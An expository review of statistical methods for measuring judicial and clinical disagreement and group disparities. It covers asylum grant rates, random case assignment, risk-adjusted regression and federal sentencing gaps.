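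Leavitt's term "effect of race" can describe an 18-point gap in the decisions of prosecutors who ignore race completely. American lawyers would call this possible disparate impact and look for a justification, whereas a gap with all else equal would suggest disparate treatment. Because Leavitt's term covers both, a reader needs to know which facts the researcher held equal before deciding whether anyone discriminated. But if few Black and white arrestees have similar files, the usual experiment, which gives both races the same files, will represent at least one group badly.

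The choice also changes the result with real data. Leavitt reanalysed a 2024 experiment by Zárate and colleagues on political campaigning in Spanish, to see whether Hispanic voters favour Hispanic candidates. He found no preference when all else was equal, but a clear one when he estimated the within-race effect, probably because Hispanic candidates more often have other traits that these voters like, such as speaking Spanish. Voters have no duty to treat candidates equally, so the finding is weak evidence about judges or doctors, but the choice of effect could also change the result of an experiment on either.

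An experimenter who signals race only through a name, such as DeShawn or Connor, doesn't fully control what readers infer. One prosecutor who reads "DeShawn" may also guess at a neighbourhood and a prior record, while another may not notice the name at all. Leavitt shows that, under certain assumptions, such an experiment can measure an effect of race only for the prosecutors whose impression of the arrestee's race depends on the name, and that this effect includes the influence of whatever else they guess from it. Experimenters can limit the guessing by stating the relevant fact. Butler and Broockman (2011) sent American state legislators requests for help under typically Black or white names, and mentioned the sender's political party in some of them so that the legislators wouldn't have to infer it from race.

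## Comparing judges and clinicians through their caseloads

An experimenter can give fifty judges the same case file, but a court assigns each case to one judge, so nobody learns what the others would have decided. Courts and hospitals have records of millions of cases, each decided once by one person. Researchers can still use these records to show that decisions depended on who made them, if they compare judges or clinicians whose caseloads were similar to begin with.

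### Making caseloads comparable

Random assignment makes caseloads alike on average, but researchers have to check that the assignment was random. Abrams, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2012), in *Do Judges Vary in Their Treatment of Race?*, studied felony cases in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago. One of the three spent several days at the courthouse watching clerks type case numbers into a computer, which picked a sitting judge at random. The researchers left out murder cases, because some judges often didn't receive them, and cases from before 1995, because they couldn't verify how the court had assigned them.

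They also tested whether the records were consistent with cases being assigned to judges at random. If so, the share of Black defendants should differ between judges only by chance. To estimate how large chance differences would be, they built 1,000 artificial sets of records, replacing each defendant with one drawn at random from the cases that began in the same month. About a quarter of these sets had a wider spread between judges than the real records, so the real spread was not unusual.

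Other courts fail this kind of test. In *How Eviction Court Governs*, Papamichalis and Ruane (2026) searched 54,273 residential eviction cases in Philadelphia, all with a known judge, for groups in which the judge might have been assigned by chance. The broad groups had enough cases, but the judges' caseloads differed. The narrower groups had better-matched caseloads but far too few cases. They concluded that the differences they found between judges described how the court worked but couldn't show what effect any judge had.

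When cases are not assigned at random, a researcher can adjust for case mix by predicting each decision from the recorded facts and comparing a judge's actual decisions with the predictions. This adjusts only for recorded facts, so if a hospital's patients are sicker in ways their charts don't show, the hospital will still look worse than it is.

Even perfectly random assignment of cases doesn't make all judges comparable. A judge who retired in 2008 and one who started in 2012 could never have received the same case. If the mix of cases changed in between, their records may differ even if they would have decided every case the same way. A fair comparison is between judges who could have received the same cases.

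### Refugee Roulette

The best-known study of this kind concerns asylum in the United States. Immigration judges must grant asylum to eligible applicants who have a well-founded fear of persecution on grounds such as race, religion or political opinion. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), the legal scholars Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag analysed almost 80,000 cases that the immigration courts had decided from 2000 to 2004. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a similar study in 2016. Auerbach and Sobel (2026), in *Measuring Public Institutions and their Agents*, review both studies, and report these ranges between judges in the same court:

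| Study | Court and applicants | Lowest grant rate | Highest grant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refugee Roulette | Los Angeles, Chinese | 9% | 81% |
| Refugee Roulette | Miami, Colombian | 5% | 88% |
| GAO | New York, all nationalities | 22.9% | 83.3% |
| GAO | Los Angeles, all nationalities | 0% | 31.3% |

The first two rows cover only judges who heard at least 50 such applicants, 23 judges in each city. Without the highest and lowest judge in each city, the range was still 50 percentage points in Los Angeles and 71 in Miami. Courts also differed, with Chinese applicants winning 76% of their cases in Orlando but 7% in Atlanta. Ramji-Nogales and her colleagues concluded that the most important moment in many cases was when a clerk randomly assigned the application to a decision-maker.

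The GAO rows cover affirmative applications from May 2007 to September 2014. Affirmative applicants first apply to an asylum officer, and go to court if the officer doesn't grant asylum and they have no other lawful status. Defensive applicants ask for asylum only after the government has begun to remove them. The GAO used a statistical model to predict a representative applicant's chance of being granted asylum by different judges with the same background. The range expected to cover 95% of those judges was 47 percentage points wide for affirmative applicants and 57 for defensive ones.

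The statisticians Auerbach and Sobel think these studies exaggerate, partly because the judges' cases may not be comparable. Defensive applicants usually learn who their judge is before they apply, and some may apply only if they draw a lenient one, so lenient and strict judges may get different kinds of applicant. Auerbach and Sobel therefore keep only affirmative cases. They compare judges only within a court, because applicants in Orlando and Atlanta may have had claims of different strength. They also select cases by the date of filing, because selecting by the date of decision mixes slow, difficult cases from years earlier with recent cases that finished quickly.

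They don't adjust for whether the applicant had a lawyer, although both earlier studies found that represented applicants did better. In more than 10% of cases, the applicant decided whether to have a lawyer after the first hearing, when the judge may already have influenced that choice. Adjusting for lawyers could then remove part of the judge's effect.

### Grant rates and agreement

For each case a judge received, Auerbach and Sobel estimate the chance that the judge would grant asylum and the chance that a randomly chosen eligible colleague would. They treat a colleague as eligible if he or she was holding preliminary hearings in the same court on the same day. They then average the differences in two ways:

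average difference = mean of (judge's chance − colleague's chance)

average size of the difference = mean of |judge's chance − colleague's chance|

If a judge is more generous than their colleagues to one nationality and stricter with another, the two differences can cancel out in the first measure, but the second counts both. Auerbach and Sobel call both measures "disparity", although the measures compare judges rather than social groups.

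Neither measure shows how often two judges would agree, since judges with equal grant rates may still choose different people. For two judges with grant rates p and q on the same cases, agreement can lie anywhere between these limits:

lowest possible agreement = |p + q − 1|

highest possible agreement = 1 − |p − q|

If two judges decide the same cases and each grants 50% of them, they could agree on anywhere from none to all of the cases. If each grants 5%, they must agree on between 90% and 100%, because both refuse nearly everybody.

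Auerbach and Sobel criticize the earlier researchers for inferring disagreement from grant rates, which they consider unwarranted even under perfect random assignment. This is a good objection when two judges' rates are close, but rates that are far apart put a low upper limit on how often the judges could agree. If the Los Angeles judges who granted 9% and 81% of Chinese applications had similar applicants, they could have agreed on at most 28% of them. The extreme pairs in *Refugee Roulette* were a lottery for anyone who might have drawn either judge, unless their caseloads differed greatly. These pairs don't show how often two ordinary judges would disagree.

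To narrow the limits, Auerbach and Sobel consider the evidence that judges see and the records omit, such as an applicant's testimony about a threat. Suppose two judges each grant half of the cases that look identical on record. Half of those applicants have strong testimony, and each judge grants asylum to 80% of them. The other half have weak testimony, and each judge grants asylum to 20%. If the judges decide independently once they have heard the testimony, they agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases in each half. A researcher who knew only the two grant rates, and assumed that the decisions were unrelated, would have estimated 50%. In general:

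agreement = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) + 2c

Here c is the covariance, which measures how much the two judges' decisions tend to go together among cases that look the same on record. In the example it is 0.09, which accounts for the extra 18 points. Auerbach and Sobel assume that testimony that makes one judge more likely to grant asylum never makes another less likely to. Under that assumption c can't be negative, which raises the lower limit. Because c can't be observed, Auerbach and Sobel try several values and compare them with the covariance that the recorded facts produce.

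### The asylum courts reanalysed

Auerbach and Sobel applied this to affirmative applications filed between May 2007 and September 2014 in the 16 busiest courts. They found an eligible alternative judge for 92,218 of the 102,388 cases. Their model combines 200 small decision trees to estimate the chance of asylum from facts such as nationality, language, family members on the application and the hearing date, along with the judge's sex and career. These are the average levels of agreement under different assumptions:

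| Assumption about the judges | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| They disagree as much as their grant rates allow | 62.7% |
| They grant at random, at their court's overall rate | 67.5% |
| Only the recorded facts connect their decisions | 73% |
| Unrecorded evidence connects them as much as the recorded facts do | 78.2% |
| Unrecorded evidence connects them twice as much | 82.7% |
| Unrecorded evidence connects them three times as much | 85.9% |
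| They agree as much as their grant rates allow | 88.4% |

Auerbach and Sobel regard 78.2% as more than reasonable, because the recorded facts include nothing about the merits of a claim. They compare it with a court where seven of the eight judges would reach the same result. Two judges drawn at random from that court would agree 75% of the time (7/8 × 6/7).

The two largest courts were very different:

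| | New York | West Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with an alternative judge | 38,873 | 24,029 |
| Grant rate, all cases | 55.8% | 8.8% |
| Average size of the difference between a judge and a colleague | 21 points | 5.8 points |
| Agreement if only recorded facts connect the decisions | about 60% | over 80% |

Among New York's twenty busiest immigration judges, three had asylum grant rates at least 22 percentage points below the court's overall rate, and four had rates at least 22 points above it. Adjusting for differences in their cases brought only one of these seven closer to the other judges. Auerbach and Sobel describe the problem as limited to six outliers and conclude that the "blanket condemnation" of immigration judges in earlier work is largely unsubstantiated.

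### How reassuring is 78% agreement?

In New York, even most of the busy judges who weren't outliers differed from a random colleague by about 18 points on average. Comparisons with the outliers account for some of that difference, but it would still matter to most applicants.

Much of the agreement elsewhere comes from low grant rates. Atlanta granted 1.7% of applications. If its judges had granted that share at random, they would still have agreed on 96.6% of cases. Across all 16 courts, judges who granted at random would have agreed 67.5% of the time, so the preferred estimate of 78.2% is only about a third of the way from there to full agreement. Auerbach and Sobel reject the usual statistic for this, Cohen's kappa, which subtracts chance agreement. They see no reason to compare real judges, who respond to features of the case, with judges who decide at random. They are right if the question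 is how often a second judge would have changed the result, but the comparison with chance is needed to tell whether the judges share a view of which applicants deserve asylum.

Judges can also agree on most applications but often disagree about which ones to grant. Suppose two judges decide the same applications, each grants 10%, and they reach the same decision on 90%. They disagree on the other 10%, so each grants 5% that the other refuses, and both grant only 5%. Half of the applicants who win before one judge would therefore lose before the other. Auerbach and Sobel define a measure of this kind, the chance that a colleague would repeat a given decision, but their results cover only overall agreement.

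Auerbach and Sobel count every outcome except a grant as "not granted". Judges granted 29.6% of the applications and denied 10.3%. Applicants abandoned 6.4% and withdrew 17.5%, and the remaining 36.2% ended in some other way, such as administrative closure or transfer. Auerbach and Sobel have a good reason to group these outcomes, since a harsh judge may lead an applicant to give up, and dropping those cases would hide the judge's effect. But two judges then count as agreeing if one would deny asylum and the other would close the case without deciding it, which can be a very different result for the applicant. Judges granted about three-quarters of the cases they either granted or denied, and the study doesn't measure how far they agreed about the merits of those cases.

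In 28.7% of cases, one judge held the first hearing and another the last. Auerbach and Sobel attribute the outcome to the first judge, because the court may not have made the later reassignments at random. This keeps the comparison fair, but it probably makes judges look more alike than they are, since some of the outcomes recorded for each judge came from another judge.

Low grant rates do not explain all the agreement, however. Washington and Chicago granted asylum at similar rates, 33.7% and 29.9%. If the judges' decisions were related only through the recorded facts, they would agree on 78% of cases in Washington and 63% in Chicago. The lowest possible agreement is 69% in Washington and 43% in Chicago. Washington's judges evidently responded to the recorded facts in much the same way, which their grant rates alone would not show.

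If two judges would agree in 78.2% of cases, about 20,000 of the 92,218 applicants would have had a different result before the alternative judge. Even at the upper limit of 88.4%, the number is about 10,700. Differences between judges may not explain all of those results, because some might have changed if the same judge had heard the case on another day. That kind of inconsistency is hardly better for an applicant who fears persecution. The image of eight judges with one dissenter may mislead, because the same average can arise in other ways. If all judges agreed on 56% of cases and split evenly on the rest, two randomly chosen judges would still agree 78% of the time, but 44% of applicants would have an even chance of winning or losing.

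Comparing judges with their peers treats a court's usual practice as the standard. Auerbach and Sobel acknowledge that this can't detect a departure from the law that all the judges share. Atlanta's judges may have agreed because nearly all their applicants had weak claims, or because the judges were all too strict. Restricting the comparison to one court removes a source of error, but also the only evidence in these records that a whole court might be unusual.

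### Several judges on one case

In some courts, several judges vote on the same case, so researchers can directly observe how often they agree. In *Monotonicity among Judges*, Sigstad examined panels of five judges in two Brazilian courts and the nine justices of the US Supreme Court. In one São Paulo courtroom, Judges Castro and Coelho decided 59 cases together and voted alike in 83% of them. Coelho was stricter in 14% and Castro in 3%.

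This pair offers a small check on the asylum calculations. The two judges voted with the prosecution in about 73% and 83% of cases. With those rates, they could have agreed in anywhere from 56% to 90% of cases, and would have agreed in 65% if their votes were unrelated. They actually agreed in 83%, as one would expect if both responded to the same evidence. But judges on a panel can also influence each other, so judges who sit alone may agree less.

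Sigstad mainly asked whether judges keep the same order of strictness from case to case, as researchers often assume when they use judge assignment to measure defendants' risk or the effects of prison. Sigstad looked at cases in which the judges disagreed and found that at least one judge voted for the stricter result while a usually stricter colleague voted for the more lenient one in 35% of these cases in the São Paulo court, 49% in the Brazilian Superior Court and 42% in the US Supreme Court.

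These percentages make the votes look more disordered than they were, because one reversed pair is enough for a case to count, and five judges form ten pairs and nine form 36. On average, such a case had about two reversed pairs in the Brazilian courts and three in the US Supreme Court. The strictest and most lenient members of a panel rarely changed places (in 4.3%, 2.6% and 1.1% of cases respectively). A reputation for severity is therefore informative about the judges at the ends of the scale, but much less so about those in the middle. The reversals are a form of the pattern noise that experiments with identical files had found.

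### Finding the cases where it matters who decides

An average over all cases can't tell a court or hospital where its decision-makers disagree. Lim, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Finding Regions of Heterogeneity in Decision-Making via Expected Conditional Covariance*, developed a way to search for those cases. One of their medical datasets had more than 400 doctors with fewer than nine patients each on average, far too few to model each doctor separately. Their method avoids this by pooling the doctors:

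1. Fit one model to all the records, which predicts the usual decision for each kind of patient.
2. Subtract the prediction from each actual decision. A doctor who prescribes a drug more often than predicted has a positive average remainder.
3. Put the doctors with positive averages in one group.
4. Find the kinds of patient for whom that group departs most from the prediction.
5. Regroup the doctors using only those patients, search again, and repeat until the set of patients stops changing.

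Suppose four doctors each treat equal numbers of older and younger patients, and together prescribe a drug to 60% of each age group. Every doctor prescribes it to 60% of their younger patients, but two prescribe it to 90% of their older patients and the other two to 30%. Over all patients, the first two doctors are 15 points above the predicted 60% and the others are 15 points below. The method groups the first two together, then locates their whole excess among older patients, where it is 30 points. Regrouping the doctors using only older patients produces the same groups, so the search stops.

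The user also has to choose a minimum size for the set of patients, because the largest differences tend to appear in very small sets. Lim and colleagues choose it by shuffling the doctors' names among the records and running the search again. Any differences between doctors in the shuffled records are due to chance. They pick the size at which the real result stands out most clearly from the shuffled ones, then test that result on records they had set aside.

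Each kind of patient must have a chance of seeing more than one doctor, but not every doctor has to see every kind. If two judges hear only felonies and two others hear only minor offences, the method can compare the judges within each pair without comparing the pairs. The researchers tested it on people's predictions of whether offenders would commit another crime, into which they had built differences, and it found the right cases. In real records of the first drug that doctors chose for diabetes, it found areas of variation that matched what clinicians already knew.

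That match is encouraging, but diabetes patients aren't assigned to doctors at random. If one doctor attracts patients with a complication that the records omit, the method may attribute the effect of the complication to the doctor's preference. Lim and colleagues warn that false discoveries are possible, and recommend treating the results as hypotheses to test on other data. They add that the method doesn't determine whether a variation is good or bad. In the example of the four doctors, the records would look the same whether the evidence for older patients was evenly balanced, so that either choice was acceptable, or two of the doctors were ignoring a known danger.

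### A different rule for each judge

Judges can differ from one another even when each decides consistently. Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* After a short hearing, these magistrates either release an arrested person on a personal bond, which requires no money in advance, or set a bail amount. They granted a personal bond in 17.5% of 22,361 cases from 2020 to 2025.

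The researchers looked for a small decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about matters such as age and earlier warrants, that reproduced each magistrate's decisions. For 17 of the 21, a tree matched at least 85% of the decisions they tested. But a tree that fitted one magistrate often fitted another badly. According to their models, for example, Judges 4 and 9 would disagree on 94% of defendants aged 24 or younger.

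Manchanda and colleagues also matched a case with two similar ones, one decided by the same magistrate and one by a colleague. The same magistrate reached the same result about 76% of the time, and the colleague about 55%. The researchers describe 55% as close to random guessing, but that would be true only if magistrates granted about half of the bonds. Two magistrates who each granted 17.5% at random would agree 71% of the time (0.175² + 0.825²). The 55% figure is therefore hard to interpret unless grants were much more common in the matched cases. The gap between 76% and 55% is better evidence that the magistrate mattered, because both figures start from the same cases.

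Even that contrast probably exaggerates how consistent each magistrate was, because the researchers first removed about 18% of all cases, the ones that no good tree for that magistrate could predict. They did this before fitting the trees and matching the cases. They read the documents for 100 of the removed cases and found an explanation every time. Some had errors on the form, and others involved charges in another county or details that only the magistrate knew. In one pair of family assaults with the same legal classification, the magistrate set bail in the more violent case and granted a personal bond in the other. Defenders of judicial discretion value this individual attention, and removing such cases makes magistrates seem to follow simple rules more closely than they do.

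French custody appeals show a similar pattern. Zambrano (2025), in *The Judge Variable*, used 18,937 rulings on whether a child should live with the mother, the father or both. French law lists factors a judge may consider but doesn't rank them. Zambrano trained some models on a single judge's rulings and one general model on the rulings of many judges. The single-judge models scored up to 92.85% on F1, a common measure of predictive accuracy, compared with 82.63% for the general model, which was trained on 20 to 100 times as many rulings. The single-judge models did poorly on other judges' cases.

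This suggests that custody judges have stable habits, but Zambrano's facts come from the text of the judgments. A judge who has decided for the mother may dwell on the facts that favour her, which would make the rulings easier to predict from the judge's own summaries. The cases also came from 36 courts across France and its overseas territories, so a model of one judge may partly reflect the local families rather than the judge's habits.

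### Do judges differ in their treatment of race?

Random assignment can also show whether judges differ in how they treat race, so Abrams and colleagues carefully verified it in Cook County. Their sample had 34,227 felony cases and 70 judges. Overall, 51% of Black defendants and 38% of white defendants went to jail or prison. This 13-point gap doesn't prove discrimination, because the two groups may have had different charges and criminal records. But under random assignment, any such differences should be about the same in every judge's caseload. If race affected all the judges' decisions equally, or not at all, their racial gaps should differ only by chance.

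The average judge had 489 cases, only about 68 of them with white defendants, so a typical judge could easily show a racial gap six points too large or too small by chance. To allow for this, the researchers again used artificial records, replacing the outcome of each case with that of a random case from the same month with a defendant of the same race. This kept the overall racial gap but removed any real differences between judges. They did this many times and compared the spread of the judges' racial gaps in the artificial records with the spread in the real ones.

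The racial gap in incarceration rates varied more between judges than chance would plausibly produce. The gap was 18 percentage points larger for a judge at the 90th percentile than for one at the 10th. Some of that difference is probably due to chance, but the test indicates that not all of it is. The racial gap in sentence length differed by ten months between the same percentiles, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from chance.

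Judges could differ in this way without thinking about race. If some judges are especially hard on drug crimes, and Black defendants are more likely to face drug charges, those judges will have larger racial gaps. Abrams and colleagues found signs that judges differed in how they treated drug crimes, but their racial gaps also varied in cases that didn't involve drugs. Judges who jailed more people overall tended to have larger gaps, and there was some evidence that Black judges had smaller ones. A judge's sex, age group and earlier work as a public defender made no clear difference to the gap.

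A defendant has reason to object to this variation even without knowing which judge is right, since the weight of race in a case shouldn't depend on which judge a computer randomly assigns. But the test can't show which group suffers. The variation could arise because some judges are harsh towards Black defendants, some are harsh towards white defendants, or both. And if all 70 judges had penalised Black defendants to the same degree, their racial gaps would have differed only by chance, and the test would not have detected the penalty.

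## Comparing groups in records: which case facts to adjust for

To find a penalty that all judges impose on one group, a researcher has to compare the groups. The groups may differ in their charges and records, so researchers usually adjust for these differences statistically and call the remaining gap the disparity. But the choice of which differences to adjust for is partly moral, and it can change the size of the gap or remove it.

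### Equal need, unequal insurance

Suppose a hospital treats patients from two groups, and group Y is sicker than group X:

| | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with high need | 40% | 60% |
| High-need patients who get treatment | 90% | 80% |
| Low-need patients who get treatment | 30% | 20% |
| All patients who get treatment | 54% | 56% |

At either level of need, patients from group Y are 10 percentage points less likely to get treatment. Y's overall treatment rate, in the last row, is still slightly higher because more of Y's patients have high need, and doctors treat high-need patients more often.

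The standard definition of a disparity in care comes from *Unequal Treatment*, a 2002 report by the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health. The definition excludes differences in the quality of care that are due to clinical need, patients' preferences or the appropriateness of the treatment, so these are the allowable factors in health care. By this definition the hospital has a disparity of 10 points, unless Y's patients want the treatment less or would benefit less from it.

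Now suppose a researcher finds the reason for the gap. At both levels of need, 75% of patients from X have insurance but only 25% of patients from Y, and doctors treat insured patients more often:

| | Insured | Uninsured |
|---|---|---|
| High need | 95% | 75% |
| Low need | 35% | 15% |

These rates are the same for both groups. Among high-need patients, they produce the original figures of 90% for X (0.75 × 95% + 0.25 × 75%) and 80% for Y (0.25 × 95% + 0.75 × 75%). A researcher who adjusts for need and insurance will therefore report no gap, while one who adjusts only for need will report a gap of 10 percentage points. Both calculations are correct, but the researchers disagree about whether a lack of insurance is a good reason for a sick person to go without treatment.

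In *Meaningful causal decompositions in health equity research*, the epidemiologist Jackson (2019) treats socioeconomic factors, including insurance, as non-allowable because society expects doctors to base treatment on the patient's condition. On this view, the 10 points are a disparity even if nobody at the hospital cares which group a patient belongs to.

The Institute's wording is less clear. As quoted in *The Target Study* (Jackson, Hsu and colleagues, 2022), the definition also excludes "access-related factors", and insurance looks like one of those. But under the same definition, researchers should also examine how health systems operate and the legal climate around them, which strongly affect who has insurance. It would be odd to examine those and then adjust for one of their main effects, so Jackson's reading seems better. A hospital that wanted to report a smaller gap could still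 quote the text to justify adjusting for insurance.

Whether a factor is allowable can also depend on what the researcher is studying. Black Americans with high blood pressure tend to be younger than white ones, and blood pressure gets harder to control with age. Jackson would adjust for age because the Black patients' younger age could otherwise hide the effects of worse care. He is less willing to adjust for diabetes when comparing patients' later health, because barriers to care have made such conditions more common among Black patients, and a clinic can manage diabetes well or badly even though it can't undo it. But diabetes is a proper reason for a doctor to choose a different treatment, so a study of treatment decisions should adjust for it.

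### Adjusting for too little and for too much

Leaving out a legitimate factor causes omitted-variable bias. In the hospital, leaving out need made a 10-point gap against group Y look like a 2-point gap in its favour. It can also make a gap appear where none exists. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, give the example of loan officers who consider applicants' payment histories. If payment history differs between races and the researcher's data don't include it, fair officers may appear to discriminate.

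The legal scholar Ian Ayres calls the opposite error, adjusting for something that isn't a good reason for different treatment, included-variable bias. His example is the high school diploma requirement at Duke Power, which the Supreme Court found unlawful in *Griggs*. If a researcher compared how often the company chose Black and white applicants, adjusting for whether each had finished high school, the gap would probably shrink because the diploma rule was helping to cause it, but that wouldn't justify the rule.

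Included-variable bias can hide deliberate discrimination too. American lenders once refused mortgages in minority neighbourhoods, a practice known as redlining. An analysis that adjusted for the applicant's neighbourhood would find no racial discrimination, even though lenders were using neighbourhood to discriminate.

A lender may be able to infer something about the risk of a loan from a borrower's postcode, and also a good deal about the borrower's race. Adjusting for postcode could therefore hide discrimination, while ignoring it could make a sensible lender look biased. A researcher can't avoid both errors simply by adding or removing facts.

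### Adjusting for risk alone

Jung and colleagues propose a remedy for decisions that have a clear and measurable aim. When police officers search pedestrians for weapons, for example, the relevant question is how likely each person is to have one. Other facts should count only as far as they help to answer it. Their method, risk-adjusted regression, has three steps:

1. Use all the recorded facts, including race, to estimate each person's chance of carrying a weapon.
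2. Compare how often officers search members of each group who have the same estimated chance, without adjusting for anything else.
3. Calculate how much the result could change if relevant facts are missing from the records.

Suppose everyone officers stop has a 5% chance of carrying a weapon, wherever the stop happens. Officers search 40% of the people they stop downtown and 20% of those they stop elsewhere. Downtown accounts for 75% of the stops of group X and 25% of the stops of group Y, so officers search 35% of X and 25% of Y. Adjusting for location would remove this gap, but a risk-adjusted regression would not, because location doesn't predict weapons. If weapons were more common downtown, the estimated risks would be higher there, which would justify some of the extra searches.

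The second step fits an equation of this form:

log odds of a search = group term + a function of estimated risk

In the example, the odds of a search are 0.35/0.65 for X and 0.25/0.75 for Y. The odds for X are about 1.6 times the odds for Y, and the group term for X is the logarithm of that ratio, 0.48.

This test for racial unfairness includes race in its estimates of risk. Jung and colleagues explain why using the example of sex. Women reoffend less often than men with similar records, so a model that ignored sex would overstate women's risk and distort the comparison. But because the test includes group membership, an officer could pass it while searching members of X more often than similar members of Y, if members of X really did carry weapons more often and the officer searched them more for that reason. This would probably be disparate treatment under American law. The method is designed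 to detect disparate impact, and it counts accurate statistical discrimination as a justification.

Jung and colleagues applied it to 2.2 million pedestrian stops in New York City from 2008 to 2011. Officers searched Black and Hispanic people more often than white people with the same estimated chance of carrying a weapon. The gaps were substantially larger than those from a standard regression that adjusted for every recorded fact, which suggests that included-variable bias can be serious. The gaps also remained when the researchers allowed search policies to differ by location. A later version by Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact*, improved the third step. Readers can now set how far, on average, the estimated risks might be from the true ones, and see the largest and smallest disparities possible within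 that limit.

The method suits weapon searches better than sentencing, where judges pursue different aims and no single risk score captures them all. The New York records also include only people officers had already stopped, so a fair rate of searches after a stop wouldn't show that the stops were fair.

### The target study

Jackson and colleagues deal with both problems, choosing the factors and choosing the people, by asking researchers to describe a study they could carry out in the real world. The researchers then imitate it with existing records. In their main example, a large American health system wants to know whether it controls high blood pressure equally well in Black and white patients. The steps are roughly as follows:

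1. Choose a short enrolment period, such as January 2023.
2. Choose the groups to compare and the conditions for entering the study, such as a diagnosis of high blood pressure and a recent visit to a doctor.
3. Choose the allowable factors, such as age and sex, and measure them by the end of the enrolment period.
4. Choose a standard population, such as the Black patients, whose mix of ages and sexes both samples will match.
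5. Select patients at random within each group, at rates that produce this mix.
6. Follow both samples from the end of enrolment for the same length of time, then compare the results.
7. Repeat the study for other months and average the gaps, giving each month the same weight for both groups.

The hospital example shows how the selection works. Suppose group Y is the standard and the hospital has 1,000 patients from group X. To match Y, the researcher selects patients from X at rates proportional to these ratios:

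high need: 60% / 40% = 1.5

low need: 40% / 60% = 0.67

The researcher must sample X's high-need patients at 2.25 times the rate of its low-need patients, and can do so by taking all 400 high-need patients and 267 of the 600 low-need ones. Doctors treated about 360 of the high-need patients and 80 of the low-need ones in this sample, which is 440 of 667, or 66%. The treatment rate for Y is 56%, so the gap is again 10 points.

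According to Jackson and colleagues, earlier methods by McGuire and colleagues (2006) and Duan and colleagues (2008) reached such figures by imagining that the patients' health changed until the two groups were equally sick, then estimating how much care they would receive. In a target study, the researcher selects patients who are already alike, so nobody has to predict how doctors would treat a healthier version of the same person. But both groups must include patients of every relevant kind. For example, if Y had high-need patients and X had none, no selection from X could match Y.

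The choice of standard population affects the answer when the gap isn't the same for everyone. If the hospital's gap were 20 points for high-need patients and zero for low-need ones, it would average 12 points with Y as the standard and 8 with X. Jackson and colleagues note that using the disadvantaged group as the standard emphasizes its experience.

The conditions for entering the study matter as much as the allowable factors. Suppose a health system has good records only for patients who use its online portal, and poor Black patients rarely sign up. The Black patients in the study will then be better off than Black patients generally, and the racial gap may look too small. If the records include income, the researcher can correct for this by selecting more of the poor Black patients who did sign up, provided they fare about as well as those who didn't. Sentencing records have a similar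 problem, because they cover only defendants whom prosecutors charged and courts convicted.

### From sentencing back to arrest

The U.S. Sentencing Commission (2023) compared federal sentences from fiscal years 2017 to 2021, adjusting for the personal and offence characteristics it had on record. Its report was still the latest in the series on the U.S. Sentencing Commission's list in September 2026. These were the gaps among men:

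| Compared with white men | Black men | Hispanic men |
|---|---|---|
| Length of all sentences | 13.4% longer | 11.2% longer |
| Likelihood of probation | 23.4% lower | 26.6% lower |
| Length of prison terms only | 4.7% longer | 1.9% longer |

The 2017 edition put the first figure for Black men at 19.1%, according to Gilna's *U.S. Sentencing Commission Report*. The Commission has since changed its methods, so the fall to 13.4% doesn't show that sentencing became fairer.

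For women, the result depended on who was included in the comparison. Hispanic women's sentences were 27.8% longer than white women's overall, but 5.9% shorter among women who went to prison. Harsher treatment of Hispanic women could produce both results. If judges give white women probation for minor offences but give Hispanic women short prison terms for similar ones, those short terms will lower the average for Hispanic women in prison. A researcher who studied only prisoners might conclude that judges favoured Hispanic women.

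All these comparisons begin late in the process. Judge Carlton Reeves, chair of the U.S. Sentencing Commission, acknowledged that the commission lacked data on the decisions of police and prosecutors. For *Racial Disparity in Federal Criminal Sentences*, Rehavi and Starr (2014) had obtained such data for an earlier period by linking the records of four federal agencies. They followed 36,659 male US citizens whose cases reached federal prosecutors in fiscal years 2006 to 2008, from arrest to sentencing. The main analysis left out drug cases because their charging data were poor.

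Most earlier researchers had adjusted for the sentence that the federal guidelines recommended. Rehavi and Starr objected that this recommendation depends on the charges and on facts that lawyers negotiate. If agents find a gun in the car that took a man to a burglary, the prosecutor may be able to add a charge that carries five extra years in prison. A lenient prosecutor may "swallow the gun" and charge only the burglary. Suppose prosecutors do this more often for white defendants, and judges then follow the guidelines exactly. Black burglars will serve longer, but a researcher who adjusts for the recommended sentence will find no gap.

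Rehavi and Starr therefore started from the offence at arrest. The table shows how much longer Black men's typical (median) sentence was than white men's, depending on what they held equal:

| Facts held equal | Black men's sentence |
|---|---|
| None | 106% longer |
| Arrest offence, and whether the case involved several people | 40% longer |
| The same, plus criminal history | 14% longer |
| The same, plus age, education and federal district | 9% longer |
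| The same, plus whether the initial charges carried a mandatory minimum sentence | 4% longer |

The percentages are converted from logarithms. Rehavi and Starr read the logarithms directly as percentages, which makes little difference except in the first two rows. When they used the Commission's more accurate record of which defendants faced a mandatory minimum at sentencing, the remaining gap was 3%, which they couldn't distinguish from zero.

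The most serious differences therefore arose before a judge chose a sentence. Prosecutors brought charges with a mandatory minimum against 7.5% of white arrestees and an estimated 12.4% of comparable Black arrestees. Researchers will find a racial gap of 9% if they treat the charge as a decision to be studied, but 3% or 4% if they treat it as a fixed fact about the case. *Estimating Gender Disparities in Federal Criminal Cases* (Starr, 2012) also measured from arrest and found that the gap in favour of women averaged over 60%, much larger than in most earlier studies.

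The 9% figure also depends on moral choices. Much of the fall from 14% came from adjusting for district, because Black arrestees were concentrated in districts where courts sentence everyone more severely. Rehavi and Starr say that district isn't legally relevant to the sentence. Adjusting for it makes sense if the aim is to find unequal treatment within each court, but to a defendant in a severe district it may look much like the hospital's insurance rule. Criminal history is a more accepted reason for a longer sentence, but Rehavi and Starr note that the guidelines weigh it heavily and that this disproportionately burdens Black defendants.

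A factor can explain a gap between groups without justifying it. In *Federal Criminal Sentencing* (2023), Black defendants' sentences were about 19 months longer on average, and demographic factors and elements of the guidelines accounted for nearly 17 of those months. Many researchers would subtract the 17 months and treat only the other two as a possible sign of discrimination. The paper instead presents the 17 months as evidence of the system's disparate impact. Whether that is right depends on whether each element of the guidelines is a good reason for a longer sentence, which the regression can't settle.

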